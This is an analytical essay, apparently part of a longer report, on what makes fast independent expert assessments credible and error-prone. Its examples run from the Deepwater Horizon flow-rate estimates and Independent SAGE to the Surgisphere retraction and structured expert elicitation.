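On 12 May BP released a 30-second video of the main leak. Within a day, at least three outside scientists had used it to estimate the flow. Steve Wereley of Purdue University used particle image velocimetry, in which software measures how far visible features move between frames. He set out his working in a report by the official team he later joined, Aliseda, Bommer and colleagues (2010), in *Deepwater Horizon Release Estimate of Rate by PIV*. Features in the plume moved 10.2 pixels in 0.067 seconds. The pipe was 21 inches wide and spanned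 124 pixels, so the plume was moving at about 0.655 metres a second, more than four times the speed in the NOAA note. He multiplied this by the area inside the pipe:

0.655 m/s × 0.203 m² ≈ 0.133 m³ a second ≈ 72,000 barrels a day

Wereley gave the figure as 72,179 barrels, plus or minus 20 percent. It covered oil and gas together, because BP had not yet said how much of the plume was gas. News reports soon dropped the distinction. ProPublica's *Gulf Oil Spill Update*, relying on a story by the broadcaster NPR, described the figure as 70,000 barrels of crude.

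The figure was much too high as an estimate of oil, because data from BP later implied that oil made up only 29 percent of the plume at the sea floor. Wereley applied this fraction, with a factor of 1.35 to convert volumes at the sea floor into barrels at the surface, and got about 28,000 barrels a day from the main leak. Another video suggested about 10,000 from the kink, for a total of 38,046 barrels a day.

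| Estimate | Method | Barrels a day |
|---|---|---|
| Official, 28 April | Speed judged by eye | 5,000 |
| Amos, 27 April | Area and thickness of the slick | 5,000–20,000 |
| MacDonald, 1 May | Area and colour of the slick | 26,500 |
| Wereley, mid-May | Video of the main leak | 72,000, including gas |
| Wereley, corrected | Video of both leaks | 38,000 |
| Woods Hole, measured 31 May | Sonar and acoustic sensors at both leaks | 59,000 |
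| Official, 2 August | Mainly pressure readings | 62,000, falling to 53,000 |

The Department of the Interior said the flow fell from 62,000 to 53,000 because the underground reservoir was being depleted. Wereley's first figure was close to 62,000 mostly by luck, because counting the gas made it too high and leaving out the kink partly offset this. The corrected figure was well below the official one.

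The official figure is also open to dispute. BP contested it in court, and in 2015 a federal judge decided that about 4 million barrels had left the reservoir, roughly a fifth less than the government's 4.9 million. However, a NOAA-led team reached an estimate very similar to the government's using chemical measurements unrelated to the video or the pipe.

The other two scientists used different methods. Timothy Crone of Columbia University estimated 50,000 to 100,000 barrels of oil and gas a day, and Eugene Chiang of the University of California, Berkeley, estimated 20,000 to 100,000. Even if only half of the flow was oil, every estimate was at least twice the official one. The agreement between the three methods was better evidence than any single estimate.

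BP told NPR that there was no way to estimate the flow accurately. Five days later it released video of the second leak and said that the plume was about half oil. On 19 May Wereley told Congress that the total was about 50,000 barrels of oil a day. The government set up its Flow Rate Technical Group the same day, and Wereley joined it. Staff of the National Commission thought that media attention and public criticism might have prompted the government to form the group. By 25 May, according to the Department of the Interior, a tube that BP had pushed into the broken pipe had at one point collected oil at a rate of 8,000 barrels a day, more than the official estimate for the entire leak. The government raised its estimate two days later.

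Better video did not immediately produce better estimates. With the official group's footage, Wereley calculated a flow of 15,000 to 35,000 barrels a day before engineers cut the pipe in June, which was further from the final figure than his earlier total. The plume was opaque, so the scientists could see only its surface, which moves more slowly than the middle. Most of the team multiplied the surface speed by about two or three to correct for this. The mixture also changed within minutes from nearly pure gas to nearly pure oil, and a short clip could show either extreme. Pressure readings avoided these problems, but they required a sensor inside BP's equipment, and the government had BP install one.

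The video probably improved the public's understanding of the spill more than it changed the clean-up. Officials said they had always prepared for a worst case, though they did not disclose the figures. The commission's staff noted that those figures were roughly right. The staff had not yet decided whether the low public estimates harmed the response, but concluded that they had damaged public trust.

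In May 2010 congressional investigators also used their legal powers to obtain a BP document that put the expected flow at 5,000 to 40,000 barrels a day, so the public figure of 5,000 was at the bottom of BP's range. Outsiders without such powers had to wait longer. In September, two months after engineers had sealed the well, Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, a group that supports whistleblowers, sued for records of the Flow Rate Technical Group's work.

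### Working by invitation

On 1 May, BP asked the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, an independent research centre in Massachusetts, to examine the failed equipment on the sea floor, which would have included measuring the flow. BP then cancelled the work, saying it needed to concentrate on containing the leak. At the end of May, with help from the US Coast Guard, the Woods Hole team put sonar and acoustic sensors on an underwater robot and measured both leaks. The team also sampled the plume, found that it was 43.7 percent oil, and calculated that 40,700 barrels a day were leaking from the end of the pipe and 18,500 from the kink. Its total of 59,200 is the closest of the early measurements to the final official figure.

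The government published a preliminary version on 10 June, but gave the flow of oil and gas in cubic metres a second. Journalists were used to barrels a day, and the commission's staff thought this was why they ignored it.

Hosts can also limit what visitors see or publish. Ira Leifer, a member of the official video team from the University of California, Santa Barbara, described the footage it received as "BP provided (and BP selected)". According to the National Commission, several members had calculated possible flows above 50,000 barrels a day by late May, but the government released only the team's minimum estimates and left out the appendices that showed the members disagreeing. The team had reasons for caution, since it thought the video was too poor to support a reliable maximum. But the published "12,000 to 25,000" barrels a day looks like a complete range, and few readers would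 have realised both numbers were minimums.

Members of groups like the Conficker Working Group are often invited because they already know people inside the companies. The Woods Hole team instead had help from the Coast Guard, which had authority over the response. The Coast Guard had not caused the leak, so it had less reason than BP to want a low estimate of its size. METR had no such intermediary with OpenAI and could see the agents' transcripts only on terms that OpenAI accepted.

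## What makes an independent group credible?

Even a group with excellent data has to persuade people who cannot repeat its work. "Credible" can mean that people believe a group or that they should, and often only one of these is true. During the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government's official estimate for a month was 5,000 barrels a day, which was badly wrong. DRASTIC, an online group investigating the origin of COVID-19, had little standing, and some of its members hid their names, but the Wuhan Institute of Virology confirmed what it had worked out about the mine in Yunnan.

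Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, concentrate on the second meaning. (Evans is the sociologist who later analysed SAGE's minutes.) They ask why anyone should value scientists' advice more than other people's, and set aside whether scientists behave in ways that inspire trust. Their answer is expertise, which they treat as a real ability acquired through experience. They also point out that politics moves faster than scientific agreement, so politicians have to choose their experts before anyone knows who was right.

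Readers of a rapid assessment can consider whether the group's members know the subject, whom they depend on, how much of their working they publish, how their earlier judgements turned out, and who else has accepted their conclusions. Each is a clue to whether the group deserves trust, but a group can also win trust through any of these without deserving it.

### Relevant expertise

Collins and Evans describe two useful levels of expertise, neither of which depends on a certificate. Interactional expertise is enough knowledge to hold an interesting conversation with a field's specialists, and contributory expertise is enough to add to the field. Their main example comes from sociologist Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, after fallout from Chernobyl contaminated the hills. The farmers knew how their sheep behaved and how rainwater moved across the fells,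 and they had long kept sheep near a nuclear plant. Collins and Evans conclude that in some respects the farmers' contributory expertise exceeded that of the government's scientists. They also hold that scientists speaking outside their specialism have no more technical authority than any other citizen.

By this standard Bellingcat's volunteers were experts at identifying vehicles from photographs, whatever their day jobs. Independent SAGE is a harder case because its joint reports on schools, masks and testing each covered a subject outside most members' specialisms. Michie (2024), in *Reflections on UK science–policy relationships in the light of Covid-19*, asks whether scientists who work across disciplines should speak publicly about matters beyond their own field. Collins and Evans would let them do so as citizens, whose views carry no extra weight. That seems slightly too strict for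 a group whose members question each other every week. A virologist who has spent months arguing with modellers probably has interactional expertise in modelling, which is enough to notice a weak assumption but not to build a better model.

Collins and Evans admit that they have almost nothing to say about which fields are relevant. In the pandemic that was often the main dispute, because epidemiologists, economists and teachers all had a claim to be heard about closing schools. Sheila Jasanoff, who studies how governments use science, responded in *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies* (2003) that public participation not only supplies missing expertise but also lets people challenge how officials have framed a question. SAGE's failure to model a lockdown until mid-March 2020 supports her argument, because people without training in epidemiology could have asked why the modellers had left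 that option out.

Outsiders can also earn credibility with experts. Epstein (1995), in *The Construction of Lay Expertise*, examines how US AIDS activists did this in the 1980s and early 1990s. They learned the technical language of clinical trials and taught it to each other at public meetings. They presented themselves as the voice of people with AIDS, whom researchers needed as trial volunteers. They combined ethical arguments with arguments about method, and took sides in existing disputes among researchers, such as whether to exclude patients who were taking other drugs. Epstein found that they changed research practices, but that tensions arose, such as a growing divide between activists who became expert in trials and those who did not.

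Few crisis groups can copy this, because the activists took years to gain their standing and had influence over something the researchers needed. A group that forms in a week mostly relies on credibility its members earned earlier, as Independent SAGE did with the credibility David King had earned as chief scientific adviser.

### Distance and closeness

A group can be independent without being neutral. Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, calls scientific advice neutral if it avoids politically contested value judgements, and independent if political actors neither constrain nor influence it. He doubts that any advice is completely neutral or completely independent. Independent SAGE was politically independent but often far from neutral, whereas SAGE aimed at neutrality while working inside government.

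The argument for keeping experts at a distance from government is that contact changes what they are willing to say. From 20 February 2020, advisers employed by the prime minister's office attended the vast majority of SAGE meetings. Birch thinks this was a problem even if the advisers never spoke. Politicians have long used scientific disagreement to justify delay, so a scientist who wants action has a reason to keep doubts private when a political adviser is listening.

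Contact with government can also shape a group's analysis. In 2020 the UK government planned for the autumn with a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which assumed that ministers would act in mid-September to stop infections rising. They did not act effectively, so in that respect events were worse than the official worst case. SAGE's modelling subgroup described the scenario as "agreed with ministers". Birch infers that the Cabinet Office had asked for optimistic assumptions about how decisively the government would act, though the published documents do not show which ministers were involved.

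According to Research Professional News, a *BMJ* paper by Holly Jarman of the University of Michigan and her colleagues found that British advisers became more transparent during the pandemic but no more autonomous, because the government still controlled the committees they sat on. Jarman's team preferred Germany's explicit separation between scientific advice and political decisions.

Experts who are too far from a crisis or its decision-makers may not know what matters. Birch accepts that advisers need to hear which policies are possible, and that in a pandemic a delay of a few days between advice and action can lead to thousands of deaths. Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist who attended SAGE, wanted both more independence and more contact with politicians. He told a *Financial Times* podcast that the group's chairs, as government employees, were not "completely independent", according to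 Research Professional News. He also complained that almost none of the scientists on its committees had spoken directly to politicians. In the Gulf oil spill, the Woods Hole team needed permission to work at the well, but its measurement was much better than the estimates that other outsiders made from satellite images.

In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), a study of scientific advisers to US regulators, Jasanoff found that advisers rarely gained authority by keeping science and policy strictly apart. They did better when they negotiated the boundary with the agency. The terms of contact between advisers and officials may therefore matter more than the amount. Birch similarly proposes that advisers hold part of every meeting without political staff, settle their disagreements there, and then present the agreed advice. Investigators working inside a company could question its staff freely and then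 draft their conclusions without them.

Financial interests are the most familiar threat to independence, and groups can at least declare them. Unpaid members may still have employers with an interest in the result, as those in the Conficker group did. The UN's scientific panel on AI has also had a dispute over conflicts of interest.

Career pressure is harder to declare than ties to a government or company. *Advocacy*, which draws on interviews with 47 climate scientists, distinguishes the fear of losing credibility with the public from the fear of losing it with colleagues, the only people able to judge the work. Those colleagues also review a scientist's papers and grant applications, so contradicting them can harm the career of even a scientist who has no such ties.

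Dependence on future access may be the most difficult pressure on a group's independence. A group that hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften its language or leave out an awkward finding, and readers cannot see an omission. This applies to METR, whose ordinary work of testing AI models depends on the companies' cooperation. Such a group's findings are not necessarily wrong, and it also has a reputation that a visibly timid report would damage. But readers can judge these pressures only if the group publishes the terms of its access, including any power the host had to remove material.

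### Openness and the cost of taking sides

When a group publishes its data and methods, outsiders can find mistakes without trusting anyone's reputation. Steve Wereley published his pixel measurements and the width of the pipe, so anyone could repeat his calculation and see where gas entered into it. Most readers will never do so, and rely on a few qualified people to check the work and on journalists to report what those people find.

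Openness about values is a separate matter, and the usual starting point is Roger Pielke's *The Honest Broker* (2007), which describes four roles for a scientist in policy. The pure scientist publishes research and leaves others to use it. The science arbiter answers factual questions. The issue advocate narrows the choice to one course of action, a role that Independent SAGE's members accepted. The honest broker sets out a wide range of options and their likely consequences so that others can choose. Pielke regards open advocacy as legitimate but objects to "stealth" advocacy, in which experts present their own preference as what the science requires.

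In Pielke's terms, the official flow-rate team in the Gulf was a science arbiter, and SAGE mostly was too. Independent SAGE's name made it sound like one as well. Honest brokers are rarer, perhaps because compiling a good list of options takes many disciplines and some time, and a crisis group usually lacks one or the other. Pielke's roles don't fit open-source investigators well. Bellingcat was not choosing between policies when it identified a missile launcher, so its method mattered more than its neutrality.

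Experiments have tested whether advocacy reduces trust in scientists. John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University ran the best-known one in 2014 and published it in 2017. They surveyed 1,235 Americans, according to The Scientist's *The Science of Science Advocacy*. Each person read a short biography of an invented climate scientist, Dave Wilson, and one of his Facebook posts. The posts covered six levels of advocacy, from sharing new climate evidence to calling for a specific policy. The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*, by one of the researchers, reports that Wilson's credibility did not noticeably fall when he argued for cutting emissions from coal-fired power stations, but did when he called for more nuclear power, the only position that lowered it. This was mild advocacy, though, and participants rated all his posts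 as more scientific than political.

In *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, Van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026) gave 996 Dutch adults a text in which a professor discussed replacing garden tiles with plants. Readers rated the professor slightly more credible when he urged them to remove their tiles than when he only gave the facts, but average scores for all versions were between 5.1 and 5.3 out of 7. Few people feel strongly about garden tiles, yet readers who cared less about climate change still tended to prefer the neutral text.

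Scientists lose more credibility when their activism is more confrontational. In *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism*, Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026) had 491 Americans compare a climate scientist who attended rallies with one who gave public lectures. The activist seemed slightly less competent, by 0.15 standard deviations. In their second experiment, with 636 people, the activist had been arrested for blocking a railway. The gap in perceived expertise grew to 0.63 standard deviations, and trust in the scientist's field fell by 0.25 standard deviations.

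Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, seem to contradict this. In a sample of 2,856 Americans, they found that joining a protest did not reduce a scientist's credibility. But as Thürmer and colleagues note, the comparison was with a scientist who had endorsed the same protest. The experiment could not show whether both scientists lost credibility by taking a side.

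Involvement in party politics damages a group's credibility most. In October 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. The following summer, Zhang (2023) recruited 4,260 Americans for *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* and told a random half about the endorsement, while the others read about the journal's new visual design. The news lowered Trump supporters' trust that *Nature* was well informed by 0.85 standard deviations and their trust that it was unbiased by 0.63. Only 23 percent of the Trump supporters who were told asked for the journal's articles on vaccines, compared with 37 percent of those who weren't. Biden supporters' trust hardly changed, and there was little evidence that the endorsement changed anyone's view of the candidates.

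Zhang also found a smaller fall of 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations in Trump supporters' trust in US scientists generally. Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin (2024) reanalysed the data in *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"* and found that the main result held up, but the evidence for this wider effect was weaker.

Individual scientists also lose credibility when they express political views. In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) showed 1,700 Americans fictional academic profiles with political posts based on real tweets. Participants rated strongly Republican scientists 39 percent less credible than neutral ones, and strongly Democratic scientists 11 percent less. Moderately partisan posts lowered credibility by 7 to 9 percent. The main results held in a second sample of 2,000 people.

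A recommendation does not have to divide people by party. In an October 2020 experiment, *Endorsements vs. information* found that an endorsement from Anthony Fauci, the US government's best-known infectious disease specialist, raised intention to get a COVID-19 vaccine by 5.5 percentage points, with no difference between the parties. An endorsement from Donald Trump lowered it by more than nine points.

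Independent SAGE probably falls between these cases. It recommended specific, unpopular policies and criticised a Conservative government by name, but it did not endorse a party. The comparison is loose because nearly all these experiments measured Americans' reactions to invented scientists within minutes. German surveys from the pandemic may help explain why such a group gets a mixed reception. *An anchor in troubled times* reports that 81 percent of Germans agreed in April 2020 that political decisions about the virus should rest on science, but the view that scientists should stay out of politics also became more common.

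All these experiments measured people's trust in scientists without testing whether it was deserved. *Nature*'s vaccine articles were just as accurate after Trump supporters stopped asking for them. An outside group may reasonably accept some loss of trust to give advice it thinks is right. But Pielke argues in *The Price of Partisan Advocacy by Science Institutions* that this may harm other people too. He blames a scientists' petition against the Strategic Defense Initiative, the US missile defence plan of the 1980s, for the lack of an authoritative independent assessment of the plan.

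### A checkable record

A record of past judgements is probably the best evidence that a group deserves trust, but new groups do not have one. Bellingcat's record became valuable only after police and judges had examined the MH17 case, years after the group's first reports.

A track record is useful only if the judgements in it were specific enough to be wrong. Many forecasts from the pandemic were not, because they left out the conditions under which they applied. The record should also be complete. People remember that DRASTIC found the DEFUSE proposal and forget the leads that went nowhere, so its best finds make it look more reliable than it usually is. And a good record in one kind of task, such as finding where a photograph was taken, may not predict skill in another, such as deciding how an epidemic began.

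### The Great Barrington Declaration and the John Snow Memorandum

When a group has no track record, people often look at who else accepts its conclusions. In October 2020, two groups of scientists published opposite advice on COVID-19, and both claimed scientific authority.

Jay Bhattacharya of Stanford, Sunetra Gupta of Oxford and Martin Kulldorff of Harvard wrote the Great Barrington Declaration, hosted by the American Institute for Economic Research, a free-market think tank. They proposed "focused protection", in which governments would shield old and vulnerable people while everyone else returned to normal life and built up immunity by catching the virus. About ten days later a group of researchers, including Martin McKee of Independent SAGE, replied in the *Lancet* with a letter that became the John Snow Memorandum. The memorandum described this approach as "a dangerous fallacy unsupported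 by scientific evidence" and recommended that governments suppress the virus until vaccines arrived.

Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, helps explain how each side argued. Boundary-work is his term for the way scientists describe science to the public in order to exclude rivals. His main example is John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist who competed for authority with both the clergy and practical engineers. Tyndall stressed experiment when arguing against the clergy, and he backed a proposal to test prayer by comparing deaths in a hospital before and after a national day of prayer for its patients. He stressed theory when arguing against the engineers, whose inventions owed little to universities. Gieryn concludes that scientists draw the line wherever it best supports their claim in a particular dispute.

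Both sides did this in October 2020. The declaration opened by describing its authors as epidemiologists and public health scientists, and the *Lancet* letter had "scientific consensus" in its title. The week the declaration appeared, Francis Collins, then director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), called its authors "fringe epidemiologists" in a private email, although they were professors at Harvard, Oxford and Stanford. Gieryn's idea explains these moves well, but it cannot show which side was right about the virus.

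Supporters of each document counted its signatories. In a 2022 *BMJ Open* paper, John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor who was sceptical of lockdowns, compared the documents' original key signatories.

| | Great Barrington Declaration | John Snow Memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Total signatures | More than 900,000, mostly from the general public | About 7,000, from scientists and health professionals |
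| Key signatories among the most cited in their fields | 21 of 47 | 15 of 34 |
| Key signatories with over 50,000 Twitter followers, April 2021 | 3 | 10 |
| Author who later ran a US health agency | Bhattacharya, NIH, 2025 | Rochelle Walensky, Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 2021 |

The Great Barrington Declaration had far more signatures and the John Snow Memorandum far more social media followers, but their shares of highly cited scientists were almost the same, at about 45 and 44 percent. Signatures were a poor measure because anyone could sign the declaration online, and journalists soon found invented names on it, including "Dr Johnny Bananas". The totals also depended on who heard about each document, and nobody counted the scientists who read one and declined to sign. If most signatories relied on the same few papers, their signatures did not represent thousands of separate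 assessments. Many signatories were also outside their own specialism, where Collins and Evans would give their opinions no special weight.

Government adoption did not settle the matter either, because each side gained official authority after an election. Biden appointed Walensky, and Trump appointed Bhattacharya.

The scientific part of the dispute was about whether governments could shield vulnerable people while the virus spread, how long immunity would last, and how soon vaccines would come. The UK gave its first vaccinations outside trials on 8 December 2020, two months after the declaration, which greatly strengthened the case for delaying infections. Later variants reinfected many people, so mass infection did not produce the lasting protection against the virus that some had hoped for. The declaration's defenders point to Sweden, which had lighter restrictions and fairly low excess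 deaths over the whole pandemic. Its critics reply that far more people died there in 2020 than in neighbouring Norway or Finland, and that Sweden never fully adopted focused protection. No other country did either, so whether governments could shield the vulnerable during a large epidemic remains largely untested.

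## Why do fast assessments go wrong, and which methods reduce the error?

Credible experts can still be wrong, and a group that publishes within days has little time to catch its errors. Errors made in haste are fairly predictable, and several methods aim to reduce them, though researchers have tested only some.

### False matches

On 15 April 2013 two bombs exploded near the finish line of the Boston Marathon and killed three people. Users of Reddit, a discussion website, started a forum to find the bombers and searched photographs of the crowd for anyone who looked suspicious. Four days after the attack, Hern (2013) complained in *When crowdsourcing goes wrong* that these users had profiled scores of innocent people, partly by race. One was 17-year-old Salah Barhoun, according to Metro US's *Reddit apologizes for Boston bombing ‘witch hunt’*.

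The FBI then released pictures of two suspects and told the public to use no others. People on Reddit and Twitter thought one suspect looked like Sunil Tripathi, a 22-year-old Brown University student who had been missing for a month, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Sunil Tripathi body found; Brown student was misidentified in Boston bombing*. The forum's moderators deleted threads that accused Tripathi, as The Daily Dot reported, but his name kept spreading. According to The World (2016), Reddit users jumped to conclusions from fragments they heard on a police scanner. Tripathi's sister received 58 phone calls between 3 and 4 a.m., many of them from reporters, according to Poynter. The bombers were the brothers Tamerlan and Dzhokhar Tsarnaev. According to CJR's *A closer look at the man wrongfully accused* (2015), Tripathi was already dead when the accusations began.

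The clues were real, since Tripathi did look something like the suspect and was missing. But people who search a large population for a match will nearly always find one. Suppose a check, such as comparing faces, wrongly matches only 1 percent of innocent people, and someone applies it to 10,000 people, one of whom is the culprit:

0.01 × 9,999 ≈ 100 innocent people matched

If a check of 10,000 people always finds the one culprit but also wrongly matches about 100 others, a person it picks out has only about a 1 in 101 chance of being guilty. If the culprit is not among the 10,000, every match is false.

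A second check with the same error rate would leave about one innocent person alongside the culprit, so the chance of guilt would rise to about 50%. This holds only if the two checks fail for different reasons. If ten more people agree that two faces look alike, their agreement adds little evidence, because the same blurry picture may mislead them all.

The police team that searched 2,481 images for the MH17 missile launcher risked mistaking a similar launcher for the right one. A feature that one launcher in ten shares would turn up in roughly 250 of those images. Because the team required all 15 features to match, its result was much stronger than a resemblance. An automated search through thousands of AI transcripts can also produce mostly false alarms, so investigators need to check a sample of the results, as METR did in the OpenAI case.

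### Shared errors

Averaging a group's estimates can reduce random errors, because overestimates partly cancel underestimates. It helps much less when members tend to make the same mistake.

Suppose each expert's error has variance σ², a measure of how widely the errors spread. Suppose also that the errors of any two experts have correlation ρ, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. Adding up the errors of n experts gives a variance of nσ² from the individuals and n(n − 1)ρσ² from the pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

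σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Adding experts reduces only the error they don't share. If 12 experts' errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, the variance of their average is 0.5 + 0.5/12 ≈ 0.54, or 54 percent, of one expert's variance. If their errors were unrelated, it would be 8 percent. At that correlation, averaging 12 experts who have all read the same data therefore reduces the variance less than averaging two independent experts.

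| Correlation between experts' errors | 3 experts | 12 experts | 100 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 8% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 47% | 27% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 54% | 51% |
| 0.8 | 87% | 82% | 80% |

The percentages give the variance of the group's average as a share of one expert's variance. Three experts with unrelated errors do better than 100 whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, so a group short of time gains more from a different source of data than from extra members. In the Gulf oil spill, three outside scientists used different methods to estimate the flow, but all of them worked from the same BP video. The video showed only the main leak, so comparing their results could not have revealed the second one.

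Nobody knows the right value of ρ for a crisis panel. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) cites earlier research that found very few experts had strongly correlated errors, so 0.5 may be too high for an ordinary panel. Crisis panels often work from the same few official figures and discuss them together, which probably raises ρ.

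Forecasts from the start of the pandemic show how a large group can err in one direction. In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 UK epidemiologists, statisticians, modellers and clinicians how many people in the UK would die of COVID-19 by the end of the year (*How well did experts and laypeople forecast*, 2021). The median answer was 30,000, and at least half were between 15,000 and 45,000. The official count was 75,346. Averaging the forecasts could not correct the error, because most were too low. The experts still did better than 2,086 members of the public, whose median answer was 20,000. The researchers recruited the experts through social media, so these were not necessarily the people advising ministers.

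### The Surgisphere data

On 22 May 2020 the *Lancet* published a study of 96,032 hospital patients with COVID-19 on six continents. It reported about 30 percent more deaths among those who had taken hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine, malaria drugs that many doctors were trying against the virus. The data came from Surgisphere, a small US company whose founder was one of the study's four authors. The World Health Organization (WHO) paused the hydroxychloroquine part of its Solidarity trial, and regulators in the UK and France also stopped recruitment to trials.

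Scientists began raising doubts about the study on social media within days, according to CIDRAP's *Controversy over data in hydroxychloroquine COVID-19 study grows*. On 28 May they posted *An open letter to Mehra et al and The Lancet* (2020), which 146 clinicians, researchers, statisticians and ethicists had signed by early June. The letter listed ten problems with the statistical analysis and data integrity. The study reported more hospital deaths in Australia than the whole country had recorded in that period. Its African hospitals supposedly accounted for nearly 25 percent of the continent's cases and 40 percent of its deaths, and supposedly all had advanced electronic monitoring. In Australia, 49 patients had taken chloroquine, which needed special authorisation there, and 50 had taken hydroxychloroquine. Mehra et al. refused to name the hospitals or share the data, citing agreements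 with the hospitals and governments that supplied it.

| Date in 2020 | Days since publication | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 0 | The *Lancet* publishes the study |
| 28 May | 6 | Outside scientists post their open letter |
| 29 May | 7 | The *Lancet* corrects the Australian figures and says the findings have not changed |
| 2 June | 11 | The *Lancet* publishes an "expression of concern" |
| 3 June | 12 | The WHO says it will resume its trial |
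| 5 June | 14 | Some of the authors retract the study |

Surgisphere said the Australian figures were wrong because it had counted a hospital in Asia as Australian. The correction cut the number of Australian patients from 609 to 63. James Watson, a statistician who had signed the letter, told The BMJ that the correction addressed only one of the ten concerns. *COVID-19 therapeutics* reports that the authors who retracted the study said they could not complete an independent audit of the data.

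The study passed peer review despite a flaw that outsiders found by comparing one column with Australia's published death toll, a check that would take an afternoon. A group relying on data it did not collect can usually check it against some public total, even if the owner refuses to share the records.

The doubts the study raised about the drug were partly justified. On the day of the retraction, investigators in the UK's RECOVERY trial announced that hydroxychloroquine did not reduce deaths among hospital patients. But failing to reduce deaths is different from raising them by 30 percent, and the Surgisphere data were not reliable evidence for either claim.

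### Publishing early

Preprints are papers made public before a journal's reviewers have approved them. Brierley, Nanni and colleagues (2022), in *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic*, compared 184 preprints with the versions that journals had published by the end of April 2020. Four people read each pair of abstracts and marked the changes. A main conclusion had changed substantially in 17.2 percent of the COVID-19 papers and 7.2 percent of the others. Only one of the 184 published versions contradicted its preprint.

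These results are fairly reassuring about early publication, but they cover only papers that journals accepted quickly. The median COVID-19 paper took 19 days from preprint to journal publication, compared with 101 days for the others. Preprints that took longer, or that no journal ever published, were probably worse. A conclusion that stays the same after peer review can also be wrong, because reviewers can miss errors, as they did with the Surgisphere study.

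Repeating the research is a harder test than comparing a preprint with its final version. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) reports 29 attempts to repeat findings with new data and enough participants to detect an effect. Nineteen succeeded and about a third failed. A failed replication does not prove the original claim false, and these claims came from social science. But the gap between this failure rate and the 17 percent found by comparing versions suggests that such comparisons reveal only some of the errors.

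### Structured expert elicitation

Groups usually discuss their members' opinions until they agree. Structured expert elicitation instead uses a fixed procedure to collect and combine estimates. In Roger Cooke's version, the Classical Model, each expert gives a middle estimate for every question and a range that should contain the truth 90 percent of the time. Some of the questions are calibration questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon know.

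The organisers score each expert on questions to which the organisers already know the answers. An expert whose 90 percent ranges miss the truth in seven cases out of ten gets almost no credit for accuracy. An expert with narrow ranges gets more credit for being informative, because anyone can be right by giving a huge range. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and experts below an accuracy threshold get no weight.

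Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, tested performance-based weighting of experts on 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. They set the weights with 80 percent of the calibration questions and tested them on the rest. The weighted combination beat a simple average of the experts' ranges in 26 of the 33 studies, a result with a probability of 0.001 if the weights made no difference. It did better because its ranges were narrower, although it was slightly less accurate statistically. Fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate.

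Cooke and colleagues extended the data to 49 studies and 530 experts and measured how far the combined estimates were from the truth. A simple average of the experts' middle estimates was typically 1.65 times as far off as the weighted combination, so the weighted combination cut the error by about 39 percent. (The abstract describes this as a 65 percent improvement.) Combining the experts' full ranges with equal weights cut the error by about 32 percent, so most of the gain came without scoring the experts. A group with no time to prepare calibration questions could still get much of the benefit by asking for ranges.

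Averaging the ends of experts' ranges can produce a range that none of them would accept. If one expert thinks a figure lies between 0 and 1 and another thinks it lies between 10 and 11, the averaged range is 5 to 6. Combining their probability distributions instead keeps both possibilities and shows readers that the experts disagree.

In another case, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200. A few very high guesses pulled the average of their middle estimates up to 533, while the middle of their combined distributions was close to 200.

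Cooke helped run these tests of his own method, and they used calibration questions because the true answers to the real questions seldom became known. The method has worked in an emergency. Scientists used it throughout the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat, which began in 1995. A group can also collect structured forecasts quickly. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* describes weekly surveys of US disease modellers that began in mid-February 2020, before any large modelling effort in the country was public.

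Marcoci and colleagues got weaker results when they used structured elicitation to judge whole studies. Participants privately estimated how likely each COVID-19 claim was to replicate, saw the other members' estimates and reasons, discussed them, and then estimated again. The 98 participants with experience of research methods classified 61 percent of the claims correctly, and the 88 beginners classified 69 percent correctly. A rule that used only the original study's p-value, a standard measure of statistical significance, was right for 76 percent. Predicting that every claim would replicate would have been right for 66 percent. There were only 29 claims, so the difference between 69 and 76 percent amounts to two claims, but the procedure did not clearly outperform these simple alternatives.

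### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies teach a method for avoiding confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Richards Heuer, who worked for the CIA, called it analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst draws a table with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side, and marks how well each item fits each hypothesis. The analyst then prefers the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, even if others have more evidence in their favour. A hypothesis with four strong points in its favour and one strong point against it would lose to one with almost no support and one weak point against it.

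Ignoring support in this way discards useful information, and experiments have found little benefit from the method. In one of them, 50 UK intelligence analysts had to judge which of four tribes a detainee belonged to, given 12 clues and the size of each tribe. Half of them, chosen at random, had just learned the method and used it. Their probabilities were off by 0.26 on average, against 0.21 for the others, though the difference could easily be chance. The analysts who used the method were better at judging which clues mattered, but their answers were no more accurate.

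Adjusting and averaging the estimates helped both groups more than the method did. Each analyst's four probabilities should have added up to 100 percent, but the totals averaged 177 percent among users of the method and 154 percent among the rest. Adjusting each analyst's numbers to add up to 100 cut the error by 35 percent. Averaging the adjusted numbers across all 50 analysts brought the total reduction to 61 percent. Most of that further gain came from averaging just two or three analysts.

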